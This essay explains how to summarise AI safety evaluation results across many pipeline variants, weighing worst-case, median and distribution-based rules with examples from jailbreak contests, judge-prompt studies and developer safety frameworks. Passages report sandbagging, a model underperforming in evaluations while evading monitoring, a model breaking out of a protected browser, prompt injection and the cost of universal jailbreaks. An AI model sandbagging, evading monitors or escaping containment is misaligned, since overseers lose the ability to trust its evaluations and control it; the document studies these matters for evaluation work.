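# Summarizing AI safety results across many evaluation pipelines: worst case, median or full distribution

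## How one safety test yields many results, and why a decision needs a summary

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or help a person do. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and governments and outside researchers run their own. The result is usually a number, such as the share of hacking exercises the model solves or the share of dangerous requests it answers. That number depends on how the evaluator built the test as well as on the model, so two careful evaluators who test the same model for the same property can get results far enough apart to support opposite decisions. An evaluator can run the test in many ways and look at the spread of results, but whoever decides whether to release the model still needs a rule for turning those results into one answer.

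### What lies between a model and its score

The *evaluation pipeline* is everything between a model and its reported score. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The evaluator writes or borrows a list of such requests, called test items, and chooses the prompt, which is the exact text the model receives. The model may work alone or inside a *scaffold*, which is software that gives it tools, memory, several steps or several copies. Sampling settings control how long each answer may be and how much randomness goes into it. There may be thousands of answers to grade, so the grader is often a *judge*, a language model with its own instructions that grades another model's answers. Finally, a scoring rule turns the grades into a number. For a refusal test, this is usually the *harmful-response rate*, the share of harmful requests to which the judge finds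 the model's answer harmful.

One complete setting of all these choices is a *variant* of the pipeline. Small differences between variants can change the score a lot. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with one automated attack that searches for text that will get a model to comply. They changed only implementation details: the template that formats the conversation, the filter on which characters the attack may use, and the numerical precision of the model. Among the setups they considered reasonable, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It dropped to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

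Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing only the permitted length of an answer could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30% under the simple text-matching scores then in use. Earlier papers had not standardized this length, and the team counted at least nine different evaluation setups among them.

The question format and the scaffold also affect safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five leading models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole test procedure and is not evidence that the models became safer or more dangerous. In a larger experiment, Gringras tested three scaffolds on six models. The scaffold that splits a question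 into pieces and sends each to a separate model call lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, while the other two stayed within 2 points of the plain model. The effect varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Some of these are *elicitation choices*, which change what the model does. A user or an attacker could make them too, for example by putting the model inside a scaffold. Others are *measurement choices*, such as the judge's instructions, which change only how the evaluator scores the model's behavior.

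### Researcher degrees of freedom and the multiverse

Psychology faced a version of this problem in the 2010s. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the decisions an analyst makes during a study, such as when to stop collecting data, which participants to leave out and which measures to combine. To show how much these decisions can affect a result, they used real data from real students to reach a conclusion that cannot be true. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the analysis found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference.

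Simmons and colleagues also simulated experiments in which there was no effect to find. The simulated analyst could do four ordinary things: choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. With these options, a test that should produce a false finding 5% of the time produced at least one in 61% of the simulated experiments.

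An analyst can end up in this position without hunting for a result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write the outcome of an analysis as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ is the analyst's choices about exclusions, categories and comparisons. The analyst may run a single test, in good faith. But if different data would have led to different, equally sensible choices, φ depends on y and the usual guarantee about false findings no longer holds. Readers of the published result see only one of the possible analyses.

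Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed the *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers list the reasonable options at every step, run the analysis on every consistent combination, and report all the results. They applied it to a published finding that fertility affects how religious women are, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. There were five reasonable definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next cycle, three ways to sort women by relationship status, and six combinations of rules for excluding participants. That makes 180 combinations, or 120 after removing those that contradict themselves. The original analysis had given a significant result (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations did. In a second, larger study of the same question, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result.

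The method has since spread to other fields. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, uses "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term for related techniques, including specification curves, which plot the results together with the choices behind them. For an AI safety test, the analogous *pipeline multiverse* is the set of variants that an evaluator could reasonably have used to test the same claim. The analogy is imperfect because the choices in the fertility example all concern data that the researchers already had, whereas an AI evaluator's elicitation choices produce new behavior.

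Steegen et al. state that a multiverse analysis yields no single value for the strength of the evidence and sets no threshold that a finding must reach. When about half the combinations supported the fertility effect and nobody had a strong argument for particular choices, they recommended that researchers reserve judgment and work on better theory and measurement. That is sound advice for researchers who can wait, but a company with a finished model must either release it or hold it back.

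### Thresholds, verdicts and safety cases

Developers have tied some of these decisions to *thresholds*, fixed levels at which a result leads to action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

Evaluators compare measurements of two properties with thresholds. *Hazard capability* is how well a model can do something dangerous when someone tries to get it to, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Safeguard efficacy* is how reliably protections stop harmful use; in simple tests it equals one minus the harmful-response rate. Risk rises with hazard capability and falls with safeguard efficacy, so a cautious evaluator who sees a spread of results looks at the highest hazard capability and the lowest safeguard efficacy.

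A *summary rule* turns the results of many variants into one number or verdict. The *verdict* is the yes-or-no conclusion about safety that follows from comparing the summary with the threshold. If n variants give the results r₁, …, rₙ, the summary rule is S and the threshold is t, a model fails a test of hazard capability when S(r₁, …, rₙ) > t and a test of safeguard efficacy when S(r₁, …, rₙ) < t. S can be the maximum or the median, for example. An evaluator who runs a single variant also uses a summary rule, which is to report that variant's result and ignore the other variants.

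A comparison with a threshold is usually one step in a longer argument. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, rail and other industries set out this argument in a *safety case*, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing body of work on applying the technique to the most advanced AI systems. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how one part of such a case could argue that a model lacks the capability to add unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides that risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, then finds tasks that stand in for the easiest scenarios and tests the model on them. If the model cannot do these tasks, it very probably cannot carry out the harder scenarios.

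AISI adds that confidence in this argument should fall as results approach the threshold, and that a developer will then need further arguments, such as ones about safeguards. A spread across variants also lowers confidence when results are near the threshold. A spread of ten points doesn't change the verdict if every result is far below the threshold, but if the threshold falls inside the spread, the verdict depends on the summary rule.

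Gringras warns against basing a release decision on a single composite score that combines benchmarks for different properties, such as bias, truthfulness and sycophancy. Summarizing variants is a narrower task, since they are all meant to test the same claim, but it can also go wrong.

### One set of answers, twelve sets of grades

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much one small part of the pipeline alone changes the results. The test used the 400 harmful text requests in HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built to compare attacks and defenses: 200 that stand alone, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage, and 100 for copyrighted material. Zhang gave each request once to each of six models, at the least random sampling setting, and saved the 2,400 answers.

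A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded every answer twelve times, with differently worded instructions each time. All twelve versions defined an answer as harmful if it contains specific, actionable information that enables the behavior in the request. The instructions told the judge either to assess each claim in the answer separately or to assess the answer as a whole, and they either gave the judge an expert persona or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three phrasings for each of these four combinations. Twelve gradings of 2,400 answers should come to 28,800, but Zhang reports 28,812 judgments, of which 27,485 contained a readable verdict.

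The models' answers never changed, so any difference between two gradings comes from the judging. Some of the differences are hard to explain from the wording of the instructions. The judge rated 20.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful when instructed to "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when instructed to "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Zhang had expected structure and persona to matter, but each moved the average rate by only 2 or 3 points. Rephrasing the instructions within a single combination of structure and persona moved a model's rate by as much as 10.8 points on average.

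Zhang prints all twelve rates for each model. Sorting them gives the following lowest, middle and highest harmful-response rates, in percent.

| Model | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 15.0 (14.95 unrounded) | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

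Suppose that a developer has promised to hold back any model with a harmful-response rate above 15%, a threshold invented for this example. If the developer summarizes by the maximum, four of the six models fail: DeepSeek V3, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Only DeepSeek V3 fails by the median, and every model passes by the minimum. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 pass under all three rules. For the other four, the verdict depends on which rule the developer applies to the same results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the closest case, with six wordings that put it above 15% and six that put it below.

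The choice of summary can also change the order of the models. GLM-5 looks slightly safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the median harmful-response rate (14.4% against 14.95%) but clearly worse by the maximum (26.6% against 21.9%). The gap between the medians is about two answers in 400, too small to support a ranking, and it is also misleading. GLM-5 has the higher rate under nine of the twelve wordings and the lower rate under two, with one tie. Its median is lower only because each model's median comes from its own two middle results, which need not belong to the same wordings. Larger differences between models persist across the wordings. DeepSeek V3 has the highest rate under all twelve, and no model has a lower rate than MiniMax M2 under any of them.

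Much of the spread comes from the 100 copyright requests, where the harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points across the twelve wordings. The rate moved by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, and by 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. Because copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, their swing shifts the overall rate by about ten points. An evaluator who looked only at weapons or hacking would therefore have seen a much narrower spread than the table shows. Zhang suggests that judges can reasonably disagree about answers to copyright requests, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. In HarmBench's own pipeline, Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by using a hashing-based program to check whether the model has produced the protected text.

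The study cannot settle which wording is right because Zhang had no human-graded answers, which are needed to correct a judge's errors. The 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 may be high because the judge caught harmful answers that it missed under other wordings, or because it called harmless answers harmful. The 13.3% may be low because the judge correctly passed harmless answers, or because it missed harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded its own answers along with the other models', so leniency toward itself may have affected its results in the table.

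Zhang ran a second experiment with three judge models, in which GLM-5 labeled 14.2% of answers harmful and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 7.9%. But GLM-5 received the third phrasing of every combination, and those phrasings had generally made Claude Sonnet 4.6 strict too, so the comparison can't separate the judge's effect from the wording's.

An evaluator who has a table like this one and can't tell which row of instructions to trust can reach a verdict in three main ways. The first is to take the worst result, meaning the highest hazard capability or the weakest safeguard under any reasonable variant. The second is to take a middle result, such as the median, the average or the score from one pipeline fixed in advance. The third is to use the shape of the whole distribution, for instance how much of it lies beyond the threshold and how far.

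## The case for the worst result: highest hazard, weakest safeguard

A developer might claim that its new model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon. That claim is false if the model gives such help under even one prompt or with one set of tools, no matter how badly it does in every other setup. Evaluators who summarize by the worst result have claims like this in mind, and they argue from three premises: the claim covers every setup an actor could use, capable actors look for the setup that works best, and overlooking a danger does far more harm than a false alarm. An evaluator who accepts all three should act on the worst result from any reasonable variant.

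### Why one result can refute a safety claim

"The model cannot do X" means that the model scores no higher than a set threshold on a dangerous task in every setup the claim covers. This is true exactly when its highest score across those setups is no higher than the threshold, so the maximum tests the claim directly. A median below the threshold does not establish the claim, because the model could still exceed the threshold in nearly half of the setups.

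For a safeguard, the worst result is the lowest block rate. Let b(v) be the share of harmful requests that the safeguard blocks in setup v. "The safeguard stops X" means that b(v) is at least the threshold t for every v, which holds exactly when the smallest b(v) is at least t. A safeguard that blocks 99% of harmful requests on average can still fail this test if one phrasing lowers the rate to 20%. The lowest rate matters because an attacker who knows that phrasing can use it every time.

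| Claim | Result that refutes it | Cautious summary | Cautious grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | A score above the threshold in one setup | Highest score | Gives credit for doubtful or partial success |
| The safeguard stops X | A block rate below the threshold in one setup | Lowest block rate (highest harmful-response rate) | Counts borderline answers as harmful |

Making every part of the pipeline strict therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious result. In a hacking test, a strict grader withholds credit unless the attack works from start to finish, which lowers the capability score and makes the model look safer. In a refusal test, a strict judge labels more answers harmful, which raises the harmful-response rate and makes the safeguard look weaker.

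If a model declines half the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge and the evaluator marks those answers wrong, the score understates what a person could learn after getting past the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows one way to measure knowledge separately from safeguards. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested four versions of OpenAI's model that shared the same trained weights and differed only in their safeguards, and it left refused answers out of the knowledge score. All four versions scored between about 59% and 62% on a difficult virology test, where the baseline for human experts is 21.6%.

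SecureBio measured safeguards by counting refusals. One of its tests asks an agent to get around the screening of synthetic DNA orders by the companies that sell it. All versions with full production safeguards refused every request. An early version without the biological classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

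The early version's safeguard efficacy was 100% with its classifiers and 2.1% without them. Which figure applies depends on whether an attacker could ever use the model without them. SecureBio considers this possible because a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) could defeat the classifiers, and because developers may turn them off for trusted customers. On that view, the evaluator should include the 2.1% when taking the minimum.

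For some pipeline choices, an evaluator can't know in advance which setting will produce the worse safety score. In Gringras's experiment, a scaffold that splits questions into pieces lowered one model's score and raised another's. The evaluator therefore has to run the model with and without the scaffold and keep the worse result.

### Which setups a claim covers

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, the level above High in its safety framework, fits the premise that a claim covers every setup. A model meets the definition if it *can* develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it *can* plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. One setup in which the model does either is enough. However, a single lucky find in one system would not meet the first condition, which requires attacks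 on many systems.

Other thresholds specify who would be using the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of leading AI developers), gives the example of an ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A claim about such people covers only the setups they could build or obtain. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise distinguishes malicious actors by how well they can draw out a model's abilities, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford. The highest score a well-funded team can reach may be weak evidence of what a lone novice could do, at least until someone on such a team publishes a tool that novices can use.

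Other safety claims don't cover every setup. If a developer says that fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations contains harmful medical advice, a bad result in one setup doesn't refute the claim. The evaluator needs to know how often people use that setup.

### How well attackers search

Public contests show that some people do search hard for weaknesses. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once.

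Most entrants failed, but an attack can spread once someone finds it. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that in earlier, similar contests, 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some successful attacks consisted of parts from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. For some models, experienced attackers found roughly ten times as many reliable attacks as FAR.AI's automated search. A developer should therefore plan for the best method in circulation, even if the typical attacker could not have invented it.

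An attacker may also face limits that an evaluator does not. Someone who collects a hundred different answers to a technical question has to recognize the right one, whereas an evaluator running a capability test has an answer key. A score that counts the best of a hundred attempts can therefore exaggerate what a novice would gain. The exaggeration is probably small in hacking, where an attacker can run a program to see whether it works, and larger in biology, where checking an answer may take a laboratory. Failed attempts against a commercial model can also alert its security staff.

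Attackers don't control measurement choices, such as how the evaluator's judge prompt is worded. Their search for weaknesses is therefore no reason to take the maximum over Zhang's twelve wordings. Taking that maximum would need a different argument, about what to do under uncertainty.

### What unequal costs justify

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing it if it is, and F the cost of holding it back if it is safe. The expected cost of release is pM and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p)F. Holding back is better when

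p > F / (M + F).

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold the model back whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1%. The ratio could be far higher for a weapon that kills many people. It also rises if the developer publishes the model's weights or thieves copy them, because the developer then can't recall the model.

However, F is not zero. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development while it strengthened its protections, and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August 2026. A company that did this repeatedly for harmless models would lose money, and its staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

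If releasing a dangerous model is worse than holding back a safe one, the evaluator is justified in setting a low bar for holding a model back. That doesn't by itself justify looking only at the worst result, because the evaluator could estimate p, the probability in the formula, from all the results together. The evaluator must also have a reason to distrust any single estimate of p.

### Maxmin expected utility

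Decision theorists have a rule for someone who has several candidate probabilities and no good grounds for choosing among them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from a set of axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker keeps a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world, works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in C, and values the option at the lowest of these figures:

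V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Here f is an option, s is a state of the world, and u(f(s)) is the utility of f's outcome in that state. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest V, which is why the rule is called *maxmin*.

The maxmin rule explains a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, whichever color they must bet on. No single probability explains this, since red and black cannot both have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. Under maxmin, if C contains every mix from 40 to 60 red balls and the prize is worth 1, a bet on either color is worth 0.4 with the unknown urn and 0.5 with the known urn.

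Suppose each variant v gives a probability p(v) that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back has a utility of zero, while releasing it gains F if it is safe and loses M if it is dangerous. The expected utility of release under variant v is then (1 − p(v))F − p(v)M. This is lowest for the variant with the highest p(v), so maxmin permits release only if that highest probability is below F / (M + F).

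If F = 1 and M = 99, the limit is 1%. Suppose three variants suggest probabilities of 0.2%, 0.3% and 2%. Their average is 0.83%, which gives release an expected utility of about +0.17. Under the worst variant, the expected utility is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so a developer who follows maxmin holds the model back.

The rule's result depends on which distributions C contains. If C contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to expected utility. If C contains every conceivable distribution, one of them makes disaster certain, so no model can pass. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person who obeys their axioms chooses as if applying the rule with some set C, but an evaluator cannot use the proof to decide which variants are credible enough to include.

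Maxmin and the argument from attackers can both support reporting the maximum, but for different reasons. If an attacker chooses the setup, the worst case is a prediction of what a good attacker will do. If the evaluator doesn't know which judge to believe, using maxmin is a choice to be cautious, because no opponent is picking the judge. A developer could reasonably accept the prediction about attackers and reject the extra caution about judges.

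### The elicitation gap and the safety margin

An evaluator can run only some of the setups in V, and an untried setup might score higher than any of them. The highest score found is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even many low scores cannot prove the claim "the model cannot do X", although a high score would refute it. This seems to undercut the worst-case view, because its supporters promise protection against the worst possible setup when they know only the worst of those tried.

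The difference between the two is the *elicitation gap*. Evaluators respond by searching harder, which shrinks the gap, and by adding a *safety margin* m to allow for what remains. The model then passes a capability test only if

highest score found + m ≤ t.

For a safeguard, the evaluator subtracts the margin from the lowest block rate found and checks that the result is at least t. A margin is large enough if it at least equals the gap, which the evaluator can't observe at the time.

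METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an early procedure for measuring a model at its strongest in 2024. The evaluator first trains the model in basic tool use and instruction following, then gives it the best available scaffold. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator should use the one that performs best. The evaluator then studies the model's failures on a set of practice tasks before running the real test.

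METR treats these failures differently according to their cause. Some are "spurious": the model refuses on ethical grounds, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model submits its work unchecked with plenty of budget left. A little training or programming would remove such problems, so the evaluator fixes them or counts the run as a success. The reported score can therefore be higher than anything the model achieved. If the model instead misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the evaluator tries to correct this on the practice tasks but counts the failure in the final test. Other failures involve tradeoffs and fall between these two kinds. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, and a remedy for one task may do harm on another.

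At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR proposed testing these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score. It also called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

In a companion experiment, METR tried to measure the gap on 195 tasks, using versions of GPT-4. With a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to be an assistant, succeeded 30% of the time, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

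These figures suggest that skipping basic training leaves a very large gap, and that further effort adds much less. METR was cautious about the second point because the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities and the team could not retrain the model freely. Two public scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one with the same model, so an evaluator can widen the gap by accident. These results come from 2023 models, and a margin based on them would be a poor guide to agents that now work for hours at a time.

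UK AISI aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. It cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Its researchers follow a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. They also record what did not work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

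A large difference between two variants is another reason to investigate further. Cisco suggests manually reviewing any model whose attack success rate differs by more than 15 points between single-message tests and longer conversations.

More effort may not help if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. The model was acting under instruction, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor, but the result still makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether low scores come from refusals or sandbagging. METR's guidance suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained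 to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

METR has more recently examined whole arguments about risk. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A test score plus a margin can support such an assessment, but the conclusion also depends on how the company uses and monitors its models.

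### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI, in line with the worst-case view, puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the danger threshold. After one set of results in 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. This wording provides some safety margin, since the company begins to act before anyone has shown that a model is over the threshold. OpenAI later confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Campus Technology, the evidence included expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These are the model's strongest demonstrations, and an average over easier and harder setups would have hidden them.

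In November 2026 OpenAI released two more models and rated each one separately in each area of risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate sections, which lets a cautious summary take the highest result for capabilities and the weakest for safeguards.

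Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives less weight to ruling a capability in or out and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company's tests for automated AI research show why fixed thresholds have become harder to use. The best of these tests have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, and the company still rates the risk "low" but with less conviction. When a model scores near the top of a test, the maximum score can no longer support a claim that the model lacks the tested capability, so the developer has to argue for safety in another way.

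The same Risk Report gives an example of a weakest path. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. An evaluator who tested only the public product could have tried thousands of prompts without finding this gap. V has to include the routes by which people reach a model as well as the prompts they type.

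In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind builds in a margin by setting an "alert threshold" for its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level of capability.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to evaluation methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities and that match what realistic malicious actors could do. They must also include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and the chance that somebody gets around the safeguards. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but developers decide its size. Because the methods have to match what realistic actors could do, the Code doesn't require developers to find the worst result in every conceivable setup.

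Outsiders often can't tell how thorough a developer's search was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard and found that none listed its elicitation conditions in enough detail. Without those details, a reader can't judge whether the highest reported score is close to the model's limit or whether a given margin is generous.

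### Three ways to rank safeguards

Taken literally, the lowest block rate makes all current safeguards look alike. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that every system AISI tested had eventually broken. By Zou's figures, attackers broke all 50 agents in the contests, so the minimum counts every agent as a complete failure, even though the average was only about one violation in every 25 conversations.

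Evaluators can keep the attacker's point of view and still tell safeguards apart if they measure how much effort it takes to break each one. Davies reported that the time AISI needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. FAR.AI measures effort in money. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, using an automated toolkit that combines known methods. It counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak* only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking, which excludes lucky single successes. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

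Breaking Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58 for an attack that worked in every field, and $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. As with capability scores, the search gives a bound on one side only, since an attacker with better methods could pay less than any of these figures. FAR.AI says its leaderboard does not certify any model as secure.

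Gray Swan's headline measure for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. Gray Swan reports 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on its chemical test, and 2.9% and 6.2% respectively on its biological test. These averages over a collection of attacks help estimate how much harmful output a given volume of attacks will produce, but a determined attacker will make more than one attempt.

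If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On the chemical figures, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 99.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The true chances are probably lower, because real attempts are not independent: a model that blocks one attack will usually block close copies of it. Even so, a model with a reassuringly low success rate per attempt can still be poorly protected against an attacker who keeps trying.

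OpenAI reports a worst-case result in one of its tests for GPT-6 Astra, which uses an automated attacker that adapts to the model's answers over several messages. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The same document reports averages for attacks that hide instructions in web pages or other material that an agent reads, where the model's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Because one test is scored by the worst attempt and the other by an average, a reader who compared the two figures would probably misjudge which defense is stronger.

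A third ranking, in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines five evaluations in one index. For each model, it takes a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Artificial Analysis makes one worst-case choice: it tests models with downloadable weights without safety classifiers, since anyone who runs such a model can leave them out. The index is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but it is weak evidence that a safeguard stops a determined attacker, because a developer can raise a model's score by reducing needless refusals without making the easiest jailbreak any harder.

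## The case for the middle result: median, average or one fixed pipeline

The worst result depends partly on how hard the evaluator looked for it. Suppose that a model's harmful-response rate is spread evenly between 0% and 20% across the reasonable ways to test it. An evaluator who tries n variants at random will find a highest rate of 20 × n / (n + 1) percent on average, which is 15% with three variants and 19.8% with 99. The median stays near 10% however many the evaluator tries. People who favor a middle result want a number that describes a typical reasonable pipeline and doesn't rise as the evaluator tries more variants.

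### What each middle number means

An evaluator can report the median or mean of the variants' results, or choose one pipeline before seeing any results and report only that one.

Comparing a median with a threshold works like a majority vote. With an odd number of variants, the median harmful-response rate is above 15% exactly when more than half of the variants give a rate above 15%, no matter how far above.

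The mean is the result to expect from a variant picked at random. Steegen et al. interpret an average across a multiverse this way, and they suggest averaging the p-values as a first step toward a formal summary. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.) The average can be read as the p-value of an imaginary study in which researchers picked one combination of choices at random and *preregistered* it, meaning they committed to it before collecting data. Steegen et al. consider this fair when all the choices seem plausible, as in their fertility example, where the options came from published papers.

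A mean can also describe real use if the evaluator weights each variant by how often people use that setup. The weighted mean then estimates the share of all requests that end in a harmful answer. A company that expects 10,000 requests a day can multiply that share by 10,000 to estimate how many harmful answers to expect each day.

A pipeline fixed in advance gives no information about the results other pipelines would produce. Steegen et al. make this criticism of preregistration in general. Preregistration stops researchers from fitting their choices to the data, but the choices may be just as arbitrary, and readers can't see whether a different choice would have changed the conclusion.

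### Fair comparisons, faulty variants and selective reporting

Evaluators often want to compare models, which requires treating them alike. In a blog post about the scaffold study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras recalls a joint exercise from late 2024 in which government testing bodies from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model the same set of mathematics problems. They got different results despite using the same prompting method, and traced the discrepancy to how their software read the answers and to limits on answer length. The three bodies could make their results comparable without finding out whose settings were best, as long as they all used the same ones, including details that few reports mention.

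A median over a shared list of variants also treats models alike, and it depends less on any one detail. But to compare two models, an evaluator should subtract their results variant by variant and take the median of the differences. In Zhang's experiment, this method would have shown GLM-5 as worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although GLM-5's median was slightly better.

A middle result also gives some protection against mistakes in the pipeline. Gringras made one while comparing two software frameworks for building agents. The program that scored multiple-choice answers searched for a capital letter standing alone, so it read the pronoun "I" as an answer. Under one framework, the models answered with a single letter, which the program read correctly. Under the other, answers averaged 765 characters and often began with phrases such as "I can determine". The gap between the frameworks was 48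 points with the bug and 15 points after Gringras corrected it.

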